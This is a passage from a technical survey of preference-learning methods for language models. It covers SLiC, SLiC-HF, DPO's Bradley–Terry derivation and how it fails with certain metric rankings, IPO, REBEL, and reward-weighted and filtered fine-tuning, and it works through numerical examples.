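The papers disagree about how necessary it is to add a supervised term to the ranking loss. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained on BRIO's ranking loss alone can no longer generate summaries and is useful only for choosing among another model's summaries. Zhao and colleagues found that SLiC kept about 85 percent of its gain without any second term. The experiments used different base models, and one loss covers a list while the other covers a single pair. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty for moving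 away from the fine-tuned model, measured on the known answer's tokens, and it worked as well as the supervised term.

SLiC improved a two-billion-parameter model on all eight datasets, which covered summarization, question answering, question writing and turning structured data into text. On one news dataset, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97. These measurements were all automatic, so they don't show whether people would prefer the new outputs. The conference version, *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2023), acknowledges that the method is also limited by its need for high-quality known answers.

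### The same loss with human feedback

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) use human judgments in *SLiC-HF*, where HF stands for human feedback. They point out that any function that picks the better of two outputs can replace similarity to a known text. The loss is the same pairwise hinge with a supervised term.

The task was to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers had about 117,000 training posts with summaries by the posts' own writers, and 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, which another team had collected in 2020 for other models. They tried two ways of using the comparisons:

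- In the direct version, they trained on the human-ranked pairs as they stood.
- In the sample-and-rank version, they first trained an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to predict the human choices. Their summarizer, with 770 million parameters, then wrote eight summaries of each post, and the ranking model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament. Eight summaries take seven comparisons, each of which yields a training pair.

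The ranking model agreed with held-out human choices 73 percent of the time. The researchers also used it to estimate how often each system's summary would beat the writer's own. The estimates were 45 percent for supervised fine-tuning, 83 percent for the direct version and 86 percent for sample-and-rank. The sample-and-rank figure is partly circular because the same model ranked the training pairs and graded the summaries. The direct version's loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer, perhaps because other models had written the training pairs.

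The human evaluation is better evidence. For each of 100 posts, three crowd workers compared four summaries without knowing where each came from.

| Summary from | Chosen as best | Average quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The post's writer (the known answer) | 13% | 3.17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5% | 3.10 |
| More fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 5% | 3.32 |
| SLiC-HF | 73% | 3.82 |

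The workers had no favourite for the remaining 4 percent. SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, at about 38 words against 24 for supervised fine-tuning, and length can sway raters. But SLiC-HF kept its lead over the fine-tuned model when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. In a separate test, workers chose SLiC-HF's summaries 66 percent of the time over those of a six-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, but this advantage largely disappeared between summaries of equal length.

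Human ratings rose after sample-and-rank training, but similarity to the known answers fell, with ROUGE-L dropping from 26.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 25.4. Zhao and colleagues expected this drop because training on human rankings does less to make the model's output resemble the known text. A similarity metric gives its top score to the known answer, so it can never rank a model's output higher. People can, and in this test they usually ranked the model's output above the known answer.

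### What the two papers can and cannot settle

SLiC-HF uses the same loss as SLiC but takes its rankings from a different source. The loss would also work with a language model's judgments, and Zhao and colleagues remark that their method does not depend on whether feedback comes from an AI or a human. The terminology changed with the source. SLiC calls its training calibration, while SLiC-HF describes learning from human preferences, so readers can learn from the terms where the rankings came from, which they could not learn from the loss alone.

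The results of SLiC and SLiC-HF can't be compared. SLiC trained PEGASUS models on eight datasets and mostly measured overlap with known answers, while SLiC-HF trained T5 models on a different dataset and measured human choices. The number of candidates, the way of generating them and the margin also differed. Most importantly, SLiC-HF includes no version that ranks the same eight summaries by similarity to the writer's own, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 73 percent came from human judgment and how much from training on ranked pairs of any kind.

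These papers don't directly compare training on ROUGE rankings with training on rankings from the human-trained ranking model. A direct comparison would rank the same sampled summaries from one model both ways, train the model on each ranking with the same hinge loss, and ask the same people to judge the results. The closest evidence is a second-hand report in the 2022 SLiC paper that the team behind the Reddit comparisons got better summaries by optimising a reward model trained on human judgments than by optimising ROUGE directly. That team used reinforcement learning, so the finding suggests that the source of the ranking matters for summaries, but it doesn't measure the effect under a ranking loss.

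## What DPO-style losses assume, and what happens when the ranking is certain

The hinge loss in SLiC stops acting on a pair once the better output leads by a preset margin, but the DPO loss has no such stopping point. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from an assumption about how people choose between two outputs, and rankings from a fixed metric violate that assumption.

### From a drift penalty to a loss on pairs

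The derivation starts with the objective from the first section, which is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. One policy does better on this objective than any other. For a given input, it gives each output y the probability

best(y) = ref(y) × exp(score(y) / β) / Z

where ref(y) is the reference model's probability for y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A short proof appears in work by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Rearranging the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ best). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when the policy equals the best one.

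These are the best policy's probabilities in the four-output example, with β at 0.5:

| Output | Metric score | Reference-model probability | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.202 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.444 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.272 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.082 | −0.45 |

This policy reaches an objective of 0.548, barely above the 0.545 that came from moving half of D's probability to A.

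The last column comes from solving the formula for the score:

score(y) = β × log(best(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z

The first term on the right, the *implicit reward*, measures how far a policy has moved its probability for y from the reference model's. For real text, nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible output. But Z is the same for all outputs to one input, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. A leads D by 0.8 in both score and implicit reward.

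Differences are all that the *Bradley–Terry model* needs. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives every item a hidden score, and the chance that A beats D is

σ(score(A) − score(D))

where σ is the logistic function. Items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 0.8 wins 69 percent of comparisons and a lead of 3 wins 95 percent. Rafailov and colleagues put implicit rewards in place of the hidden scores, and then look for the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable. That gives the DPO loss for one pair:

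−log σ(β log(policy(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − β log(policy(rejected) / ref(rejected)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison is a noisy sign of a hidden score, and the amount of noise indicates how far apart two scores are. Suppose people compare A with D 100 times, and A wins 69 times. D's 31 wins are the evidence that A leads by 0.8. If A led by 3, D would have won only about five times. The DPO loss, averaged over those 100 comparisons, is lowest when the gap in implicit reward is 0.8, so the log ratio of A to D has to shift by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A goes from half as probable as D to about 2.5 times as probable, as in the best policy above.

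### Removing the noise

A fixed metric ranks A above D in all 100 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model can match this only if σ(gap) equals 1, which no finite gap achieves. The table compares the loss in the two cases.

| Gap in implicit reward | A's probability as a multiple of D's | Average loss if A wins 69% of the time | Loss if A always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
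| 2 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 1.56 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 240 million | 3.10 | 0.00005 |

With noisy comparisons, the loss falls to a minimum as the gap grows and then rises, because each win for D adds more to the loss when the gap is larger. If the ranking is certain, D never wins, so the loss keeps falling.

Changing β doesn't help. A larger β reduces the shift in the log ratio needed to fit a finite gap, but an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the drift penalty gets weaker as preferences become more certain, and that at full certainty the best policy never produces the losing output, whatever the penalty. They checked this on a toy problem with three outputs and one comparison for each pair, in which the first output beat both others and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability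 to the first output at every penalty strength they tried. The probability of an output that never wins goes to zero. In a pipeline that keeps only the best and worst of 32 translations, most texts appear in the training data once, so nearly every rejected translation never wins a comparison.

Human data can look just as certain. Most datasets record one judgment per pair, so if 80 percent of people would choose response A, a single annotator will usually report that A won. The loss then has no minimum here either. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) distinguishes this from a preference that really is certain. A researcher can fix the problem in human data by asking more people, since some will choose the other response and the estimated gap will become finite. DPO's assumption is therefore a reasonable idealisation of human judgments,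 even though the data represent them badly, but it is false for a fixed metric, which never changes its answer.

This failure affects the size of the gap but not its direction. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define a policy's contextual preference accuracy as the share of pairs in which it has raised the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, compared with the reference model. They prove that as the loss approaches its minimum, this accuracy approaches its maximum. When the rankings are certain, every pair that has moved the wrong way has a loss of at least 0.69, so if the average loss is 0.02, at most 3 percent of pairs can have moved the wrong way. DPO can therefore learn from a metric which output in a pair should become relatively more likely, but the pairs contain no information about how much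 more likely it should become.

Training directly on the metric's scores, as in minimum risk training, avoids an infinite target when it includes a drift penalty, because the scores are finite and the best policy is therefore a finite distance from the starting model. The infinite target appears only when a pipeline converts the scores into wins and losses and then uses a loss function that estimates scores from them.

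### Losses with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed *identity preference optimization*, or IPO, to keep the drift penalty effective when preferences are certain. Its objective replaces the hidden score with a probability, namely the chance that the policy's output beats an output drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. A probability can't exceed 1, so even a certain win is worth a limited amount, and a penalty of finite strength can balance it. For a single recorded pair, the loss is proportional to

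(shift − 1 / (2τ))²

where the shift is the change in the log ratio of chosen to rejected since the reference model, and τ plays the part of β. At τ = 0.5 the target shift is 1, which would make A about 1.4 times as probable as D. If training pushes the shift past 1, the loss rises again.

The IPO paper's simplest example has two outputs that start out equally probable, one of which always wins. DPO gives the winner probability 1 whatever the strength τ of the KL penalty, while IPO gives it σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.73 for τ = 0.5 and 0.52 for τ = 5.

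IPO's target doesn't depend on the size of the score gap, though. When A scores 0.9 and D 0.1, the target is 1, and it would still be 1 if they scored 0.61 and 0.49. Pairs can have different effects only if outputs are compared with several others. Suppose a pipeline compared random samples from the reference model and kept every result. If a comparison between identical outputs counts as half a win, A would win 95 percent of the time, B 70, C 35 and D 10. IPO would then shift A against D by (0.95 − 0.10) / 0.5 = 1.7, close to the 1.6 implied by the scores. But it would shift B against C by 0.7, while their scores of 0.6 and 0.5 imply only 0.2. B and C are common outputs, so which of them ranks higher has a large effect on their win rates, even if the difference in quality is small.

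*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO also controls only the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities. Both probabilities can therefore still fall together, as they can under SLiC's hinge loss.

A developer who has a metric can take the target from the scores. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the same formula for the best policy as DPO and subtract one output's score from the other's to remove Z. They skip the Bradley–Terry model and fit the difference by ordinary least squares:

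(β × shift − (score(A) − score(D)))²

They write the constant as 1/η instead of β. The loss is zero when the shift is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which is the target that the drift-penalised objective implies for the pair. Their method needs only a function that returns a number for an output, and they give the ROUGE score against a human response as an example.

| Loss | Target shift for scores of 0.9 and 0.1 | Target shift for scores of 0.61 and 0.49 |
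|---|---|---|
| DPO, certain ranking | None | None |
| IPO, τ = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression on score differences, β = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.24 |

This is supervised learning with a score difference as the label, and Gao and colleagues describe their theory as a reduction from reinforcement learning to supervised learning. They prove that if the regression is accurate on average over the sampled pairs, the trained policy can perform comparably to any policy whose outputs the sampling covers. Coverage matters because fitting A against D perfectly gives no information about B or C. Determining the whole policy in the four-output example would take at least three pairs linking all four outputs.

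Their summarization experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the scores. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts with REBEL and with a repeated version of DPO that drew fresh pairs from the current model. A learned reward model scored the summaries for both methods, but DPO received only the winner of each pair. GPT-4 preferred the DPO-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 47.2 percent of the time with 1.4 billion parameters and 63.1 percent with 2.8 billion. It preferred the REBEL-trained model's summaries 55.1 and 70.2 percent of the time. The REBEL models also drifted a little further from the reference model, which could account for some of the gain.

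In a second experiment, closer to the translation pipeline, Gao and colleagues sampled five replies per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained on the best and worst. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the original model had a length-adjusted win rate of 22.9 percent. One round of DPO raised it to 44.9 percent, and one round of REBEL on the same pairs raised it to 48.3. Without the length adjustment, the two were nearly equal at 41.6 and 41.8, and on most other benchmarks they differed by less than a point. Gao and colleagues attribute REBEL's lead to the score gaps. They may be right, but on this evidence most of the improvement came from information already in the plain pairs. In SLiC's experiments, a loss that used the size of the gap did slightly worse than one that ignored it, which is another reason not to expect much from the scores alone.

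For pass/fail metrics, regression adds even less. Every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution has a score difference of 1, so the target shift is always 1/β. IPO has the same target when τ is half of β. Regression could still learn from ties, which a loss that requires a winner has to discard. Two correct solutions have a score difference of 0, so their target shift is 0.

### Drawing the good and the bad outputs separately

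So far the scores came first and the comparisons followed from them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the pairs instead and ask what scores Bradley–Terry training will find in them. Their clearest answer covers data in which, for each input, one process draws the chosen output and a separate process draws the rejected output, independently of the first. Training then recovers

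score(y) = log(good(y) / bad(y))

where good(y) is how often the first process produces y and bad(y) is how often the second does.

Suppose that A makes up 40 percent of chosen outputs and 10 percent of rejected ones, while D makes up 10 percent of chosen outputs and 40 percent of rejected ones. The pair "A over D" occurs with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and "D over A" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so A wins 16 out of 17 comparisons between the two. In the Bradley–Terry model, their scores therefore differ by log 16. This equals log 4 minus log ¼, where 4 and ¼ are the ratios of chosen share to rejected share for A and D.

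In DPO the implicit reward has to match this score, so the trained policy is proportional to ref(y) × (good(y) / bad(y))^(1/β). If the rejected outputs are ordinary samples from the reference model and β is 1, then ref(y) and bad(y) cancel and the policy equals good(y). Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen outputs has the same solution, even though it doesn't use the rejected outputs.

This account does not require anyone to have a preference. Pukdee and colleagues note that the same log ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell real data from artificial noise. They add that a developer can enforce independence by using separate generators for good and bad outputs.

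Their formula gives a finite score only if every output could appear on either side of a pair, which a pass/fail check rules out. Suppose A and B pass and C and D fail. Even if a pipeline draws the passing and failing samples independently, bad(A) and good(D) are zero, so A's score is the logarithm of something divided by zero and D's is the logarithm of zero. The best possible solution puts no probability on C or D, but how it divides the rest between A and B is undetermined because no pair compares them. With a score of 1 for a pass and β at 0.5, the drift-penalised objective instead raises the combined probability of A and B from 0.50 to 0.88 and keeps B four times as probable as A.

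These pairs therefore contain no information beyond the original pass/fail labels, and calling them preferences does not add any. A researcher could use the same labels to train an ordinary binary classifier to separate correct from incorrect solutions. Unlike that classifier, DPO makes the separation with the language model's own log-probabilities, so training also changes what the model writes.

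Best-versus-worst selection has the opposite problem. The middle outputs can appear on either side, but the draws are no longer independent, because the pipeline picks both members of a pair from one batch by comparing their scores. In the four-output example with batches of two, leaving out batches that contain the same output twice, C is chosen when paired with D, and B is rejected when paired with A. If the two sides were independent, about 2 percent of all pairs would have C chosen and B rejected. In fact no pairs do, because B always outscores C.

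Pukdee and colleagues warn that strong dependence of this kind can make the Bradley–Terry model a poor fit. They give the example of a chosen output that someone made by editing the rejected one. When the model doesn't fit, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry probabilities to the real ones, averaged over the pairs that appear in the data. More data doesn't remove the remaining error. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the model fitted and by 6.6 points when it didn't. When the rankings are certain, training can't reach even the closest fit, because that would require infinite scores. Pukdee and colleagues avoid this problem in their bounds on how much data training needs by limiting how large a score can be.

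A pipeline could restore independence by shuffling, which means matching the winner of one batch with the loser of another batch for the same input. In the example, B and C would get finite scores of 1.6 and −0.9, but A would still never lose and D would never win. The scores of B and C would be finite only because shuffling mislabels a few pairs, marking the worse output as "chosen" and the better one as "rejected".

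Large gaps do have one advantage. The same researchers show that the further apart two true scores are, the more estimation error it takes to reverse their order. When they spaced the scores of 16 items evenly, which kept the order but widened the narrowest gaps, training recovered more of the ranking, especially from small datasets. In this respect, certainty does no harm if a developer only wants the order.

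### What equivalence to reward optimisation requires

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as another way to reach the best policy under the drift-penalised objective. When the ranking is certain, that equivalence fails at the step that infers scores from comparisons. Recent theoretical work has examined other steps, and its results rest on quite different assumptions.

There may be no hidden scores that could have produced the comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent, then A must beat C about 78 percent of the time. If people chose A over C 95 percent of the time, no set of scores would fit, even if nobody's choices formed a cycle. Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch in such three-way comparisons and prove that it limits how low the loss can go. A bigger network can represent more complicated scores, but it can't make inconsistent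 percentages consistent. They assume in their proof that no preference is completely certain.

The differences between a fixed metric's scores add up exactly, so the metric has the kind of underlying score that Bradley and Terry could only assume for people. But the certain rankings made from it have infinite log-odds, so they fall outside the Bradley-Terry model, which requires finite log-odds.

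Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, question the assumption that training can set the probability of every output separately. Real language models share their parameters across all outputs, so raising one probability changes others. They construct a case with three outputs that start out equally probable and have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, which can raise the first output's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO raises the probability of the first because it usually wins. The second output, which has the highest reward, then becomes less probable, and the average reward falls below its starting level. This happens even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The proof covers the case of a large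 β, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

In general, DPO finds the implicit rewards closest to the true rewards that the model can express, and weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. Best-versus-worst selection deliberately makes those weights very uneven. The effect on the middle-ranked outputs it leaves out depends on which parameters they share with the best and worst outputs.

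In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and reward optimisation are equivalent only if the best policy under the reward objective makes each chosen output more probable than the rejected one. In the running example, this holds at β = 0.5, where A ends up 2.5 times as probable as D. It fails at β = 2 because the penalty preserves the reference model's ordering. The shift is only 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, which leaves A about three quarters as probable as D.

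They are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee a policy that favours the chosen output. But the claim that the equivalence depends on this condition seems too strong. The algebra linking score differences to shifts in the log ratio holds whether or not A overtakes D. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can set each probability freely, both methods would arrive at the same shift of 0.4. Their condition only determines whether this shared solution ranks the pair correctly.

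In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask what a preference-trained model should be good at. They require an evaluation to rise with the probability that people prefer the model's output and to weight inputs and outputs by how often they occur, and they prove that only a form of win rate does both. DPO falls short by this standard because a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. In their experiments, however, methods that optimise win rate directly did worse than the theory suggests, because they are hard to train. They recommend that DPO users use win rate to choose which saved version of a model to keep.

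Their proof excludes average reward as an evaluation because pairwise data don't contain rewards. That reason disappears when a metric ranked the pairs, and average score and win rate can disagree. With the win rates from the IPO example, moving 0.10 of probability from B to C and 0.05 from D to C raises the average score by 0.01 but lowers the win rate against the reference model by about 2 percentage points. When people rank the pairs, they report only choices, so win rate may be the best available measure. A developer who says that a metric-trained model "learned preferences" has to decide whether the model was meant to improve average score or win rate.

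### Early stopping and limited capacity

In practice, nobody trains until a gap becomes infinite. A defender of DPO on metric-ranked pairs can reply that early stopping and limited network capacity keep the gaps moderate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues list early stopping as a way to curb the problem. They also suggest that standard RLHF happens to avoid it because regularisation keeps its reward models' scores small, even though in theory the models should learn infinite scores from one-sided data.

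The infinite target may never matter, because training approaches it very slowly. The DPO gradient gives a pair less weight as its gap grows. In a simplified model where small gradient steps move the gap directly, reaching a gap of 5 takes about 75 times as many steps as reaching 0.8, and reaching 10 takes about 145 times as many as reaching 5.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. Chen, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train models of up to seven billion parameters on human comparisons, and examined the pairs in which the reference model gave the rejected output the higher probability. In the run they describe in most detail, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, training had reversed the order in fewer than 10 percent of these pairs by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. They conclude that real training ends far from the theoretical optimum. The reference model's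 mistakes were a large part of the reason. For A and D, where the rejected output is only twice as probable, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.53 before A overtakes D. If β is 0.1 and the rejected output starts out ahead by 50 in log-probability, which is possible for long texts, the loss has to fall below 0.007.

Cho notes in *Continued musing on DPO* that if a hinge replaced DPO's logistic function, the reference model's log ratio would serve as the margin. SLiC requires every better output to lead by the same amount, while this version of DPO would require A to do no worse against D than it did before training. Cho has "a nagging feeling that DPO isn't what people claim it is", and suspects that its success owes much to luck and tuning, including early stopping.

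The reply shows that gaps stay finite, but it doesn't justify the derivation. In the derivation, β and the scores alone determine the gap, whereas under early stopping the gap also depends on the number of steps and the learning rate. Early stopping is also an unreliable safeguard. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's implicit rewards grew towards infinity and even chosen outputs often ended with almost no probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that win rate and ranking accuracy improved together at first, then moved in opposite directions as the model got further from its starting point. The loss on held-out data was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so a developer who watches only the loss would stop too late.

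A network with too little capacity to fully predict a metric's rankings will get some new pairs wrong, and those errors keep the gap that minimises the loss on new pairs finite, as human disagreement does in the Bradley–Terry model. If a trained model favours the right output in 69 percent of unseen pairs and its gaps are all about the same size, the loss on those pairs is lowest when the gap is 0.8, just as if people had chosen A over D 69 times out of 100. Stopping training when the held-out loss is lowest would give roughly that gap.

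But this 0.8 reflects how well the network can predict which output the metric ranks higher, not the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. A trivial flaw that always lowers a translation's score a little would be easy to learn and would get a large gap, while a wrong date that lowers the score a lot but is hard to detect would get a small one.

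## Reward-weighted regression and fine-tuning on the best outputs

DPO's target becomes infinite because the pipeline turns scores into wins and losses. A pipeline that has already sampled and scored its outputs can skip that step and train on the high-scoring ones with the ordinary supervised loss. This method needs no pairs, so it can serve as a baseline for judging what pairwise comparisons add.

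### Filtering and weighting

*Filtered fine-tuning* is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own high-scoring outputs. Some pipelines keep every output above a threshold, and others keep only the best of each batch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics, compares the method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning takes its targets from a dataset that people selected, while filtered fine-tuning takes them from the model's own outputs, using a rule to keep those with the correct answer.

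*Reward-weighted regression* (RWR) keeps every output but multiplies its supervised loss by a weight that grows with its score. Peters and Schaal developed it for robot arms in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007), building on 1997 work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. The method adds random noise to the arm's motor commands, measures the immediate reward for each, and refits the controller so that better-rewarded commands count more. Because the noise follows a normal distribution, the refitting is a weighted least-squares regression. The weights can't be negative, so Peters and Schaal passed the rewards through an exponential function.

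Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, give the version for language models, in which the loss for an output y is

−exp(score(y) / β) × log policy(y)

This loss never directly lowers an output's probability. Bad outputs get smaller weights, but the weights are still positive, so the model learns to imitate those outputs a little. This probably hurt RWR in their own experiment, where it came last of five methods, behind plain supervised fine-tuning, in both human and GPT-4 evaluations. The data included responses that people had rejected, and with β at 5 and most scores between −2.5 and 2.5, the best responses in that range counted only about 2.7 times as much as the worst.

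### The policy each method aims for

If 70 percent of the targets for an input are one answer and 30 percent are another, the supervised loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Weights work the same way. When the samples come from the reference model, the loss is lowest when each output's probability is proportional to its reference-model probability times its weight. These are the targets for the four-output example, with β at 0.5:

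| Output | Metric score | Reference-model probability | exp(score / β) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.10 | 6.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.40 | 3.32 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The last column shows the best policy under the drift-penalised objective, which DPO is designed to reach using comparisons. RWR has the same optimum but doesn't use pairs, hidden scores or a model of human choice.

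Other ways of selecting or weighting the same samples lead to different policies:

| Training targets | A | B | C | D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference model) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All outputs, weighted by exp(score / 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| All outputs, weighted by score | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Outputs that score above 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
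| The best of 4 samples | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| The best of 32 samples | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| The best possible output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Keeping only the best output puts all the weight on A if the pipeline draws enough samples to find it. With four samples per batch, A is missing from about two thirds of batches, and the pipeline usually keeps B from those.

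Each of these rows sets all four probabilities. The pair A over D sets none of them, and under a DPO loss it doesn't even set a finite ratio between A and D. As with SLiC's hinge loss, A's probability could fall as long as D's fell faster. Supervised training on A alone rules that out, because its loss falls only when A becomes more probable. It uses less information than the pair because it leaves out D, but it sets a definite target.

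RWR and the drift-penalised objective can still produce different models. RWR minimises KL(best ‖ policy), whereas maximising the drift-penalised objective minimises KL(policy ‖ best). If a network can't match the target exactly, RWR mainly penalises the policy for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under the target, so the policy tends to spread out. The drift-penalised objective mainly penalises the policy for producing outputs that are rare under the target, so the policy may concentrate on a few good outputs.

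### Targets built around the known answer

Filtered fine-tuning and RWR both learn from what the model happens to write. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, build the targets from the known answer and the metric alone. They give every possible output y a target probability proportional to

exp(score(y) / τ)

where the score measures similarity to the known answer and the temperature τ controls how far the targets spread. The formula is like RWR's but has no reference-model factor. Over outputs A to D, with τ at 0.5, it gives 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.09. A now comes first, because the reference model's low probability for it no longer counts.

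To draw from this distribution, the method scores outputs by edit distance, which is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to recover the known answer. A program picks a distance, then makes that many random edits. For a ten-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 630,000 sentences at distance one, and most of them are bad. If the known answer is "The meeting was postponed until Friday", replacing "Friday" with "spoon" gives the same edit distance as replacing it with "Monday".

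The method nevertheless improved on ordinary supervised training in speech recognition and machine translation. It worked best at temperatures that moved much of the weight away from the known answer, so training rarely used the original sentence unaltered. Norouzi and colleagues argue that ordinary training treats all wrong outputs as equally wrong, while their targets give higher probability to wrong outputs that are closer to the known answer.

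At a temperature of zero, the target is the known answer alone and the method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. At higher temperatures, the method has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that maximises the average score plus a bonus for varied outputs, although it minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The metric orders every possible output, which no set of pairs does, but Norouzi and colleagues still describe the method as maximum likelihood, the standard name for supervised training of this kind.

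### A lower bound on the average score

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that choosing good outputs and imitating them is closely related to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward directly. Drawing on earlier work in robotics, they show that filtered fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on that average.

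For a pass/fail metric, the average reward is the policy's pass rate. The proof takes three steps.

1. Write the policy's probability for each passing output as ref(y) × u, where u is the ratio policy(y) / ref(y).
2. Use the fact that u is always at least 1 + log u for positive u, and equals it only when u is 1.
3. Add up over all passing outputs.

The result is

pass rate ≥ sum over passing outputs of ref(y) × (1 + log(policy(y) / ref(y)))

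Training can change only the term containing log policy(y). Up to a constant factor, that term is the policy's average log-probability on passing samples from the reference model, which filtered fine-tuning maximises. This assumes that the policy never writes anything the reference model could not have written.

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, prove the same result for any nonnegative score. Each output counts in proportion to its score, so the result covers RWR with plain scores as weights. With exponential weights, the bound applies to the average of exp(score / β) instead of the average score.

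Suppose A and B pass and C and D fail, so the reference model's pass rate is 0.50. Before training, every ratio is 1 and the bound is also 0.50. Because the bound starts equal to the true pass rate, a policy that raises the bound must raise the true pass rate by at least as much. Filtered fine-tuning aims for probabilities of 0.20 on A and 0.80 on B. At that target, both ratios are 2, the bound is 0.5 × (1 + log 2) ≈ 0.85, and the true pass rate is 1.

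The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the reference model, and it loosens most when the reference model rarely succeeds. If the reference model passes 5 percent of the time, the bound for a policy that always passes is only 0.20.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, apply the argument to ordinary supervised fine-tuning by giving a reward of 1 for reproducing the known answer and 0 for everything else. Their proposition drops the additive constants and claims only that the average reward is at least a positive constant times an average log-probability. This is true of any policy, because the reward is never negative and the log-probability of a text is never positive. The bound guarantees an improvement only when the constants are included, because it then equals the true average reward at the starting policy.

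A translator's sentence is one of many good translations, so the probability of reproducing it word for word is a poor measure of translation quality. A lower bound on that probability connects supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning only for a reward few people would choose, one given for exactly matching the translator's sentence.

### When a fixed set of successes runs out

Qin and Springenberg use a simple example to show how the loose bound can hurt performance. An agent chooses between a left lever that works half the time and a right lever that always works. The reference policy pulls each equally often, so its successes contain twice as many right pulls as left ones. Supervised training on those successes gives a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time and succeeds 5/6 of the time, although always pulling right would succeed every time. They attribute the shortfall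 to discarding the failures.

A fixed metric always gives the same output the same score, so this can't happen with whole outputs that the model can tell apart, but it can happen with methods of solution. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often to solve word problems. One always works, and the other works on half the problems, but the model can't tell in advance which half. Fine-tuning on correct solutions would then leave it using the unreliable method a third of the time.

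However, discarding the failures may not be the real cause. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) split the reinforcement learning gradient for a pass/fail reward into a part from successes and a part from failures, and note that supervised fine-tuning drops the part from failures. But this split depends on subtracting the pass rate from each reward, which changes the noise in the gradient but not its average. Without the subtraction, failures have a reward of 0 and contribute nothing to the gradient. Training still makes failures less likely, because probabilities must sum to 1 and the successes become more likely.

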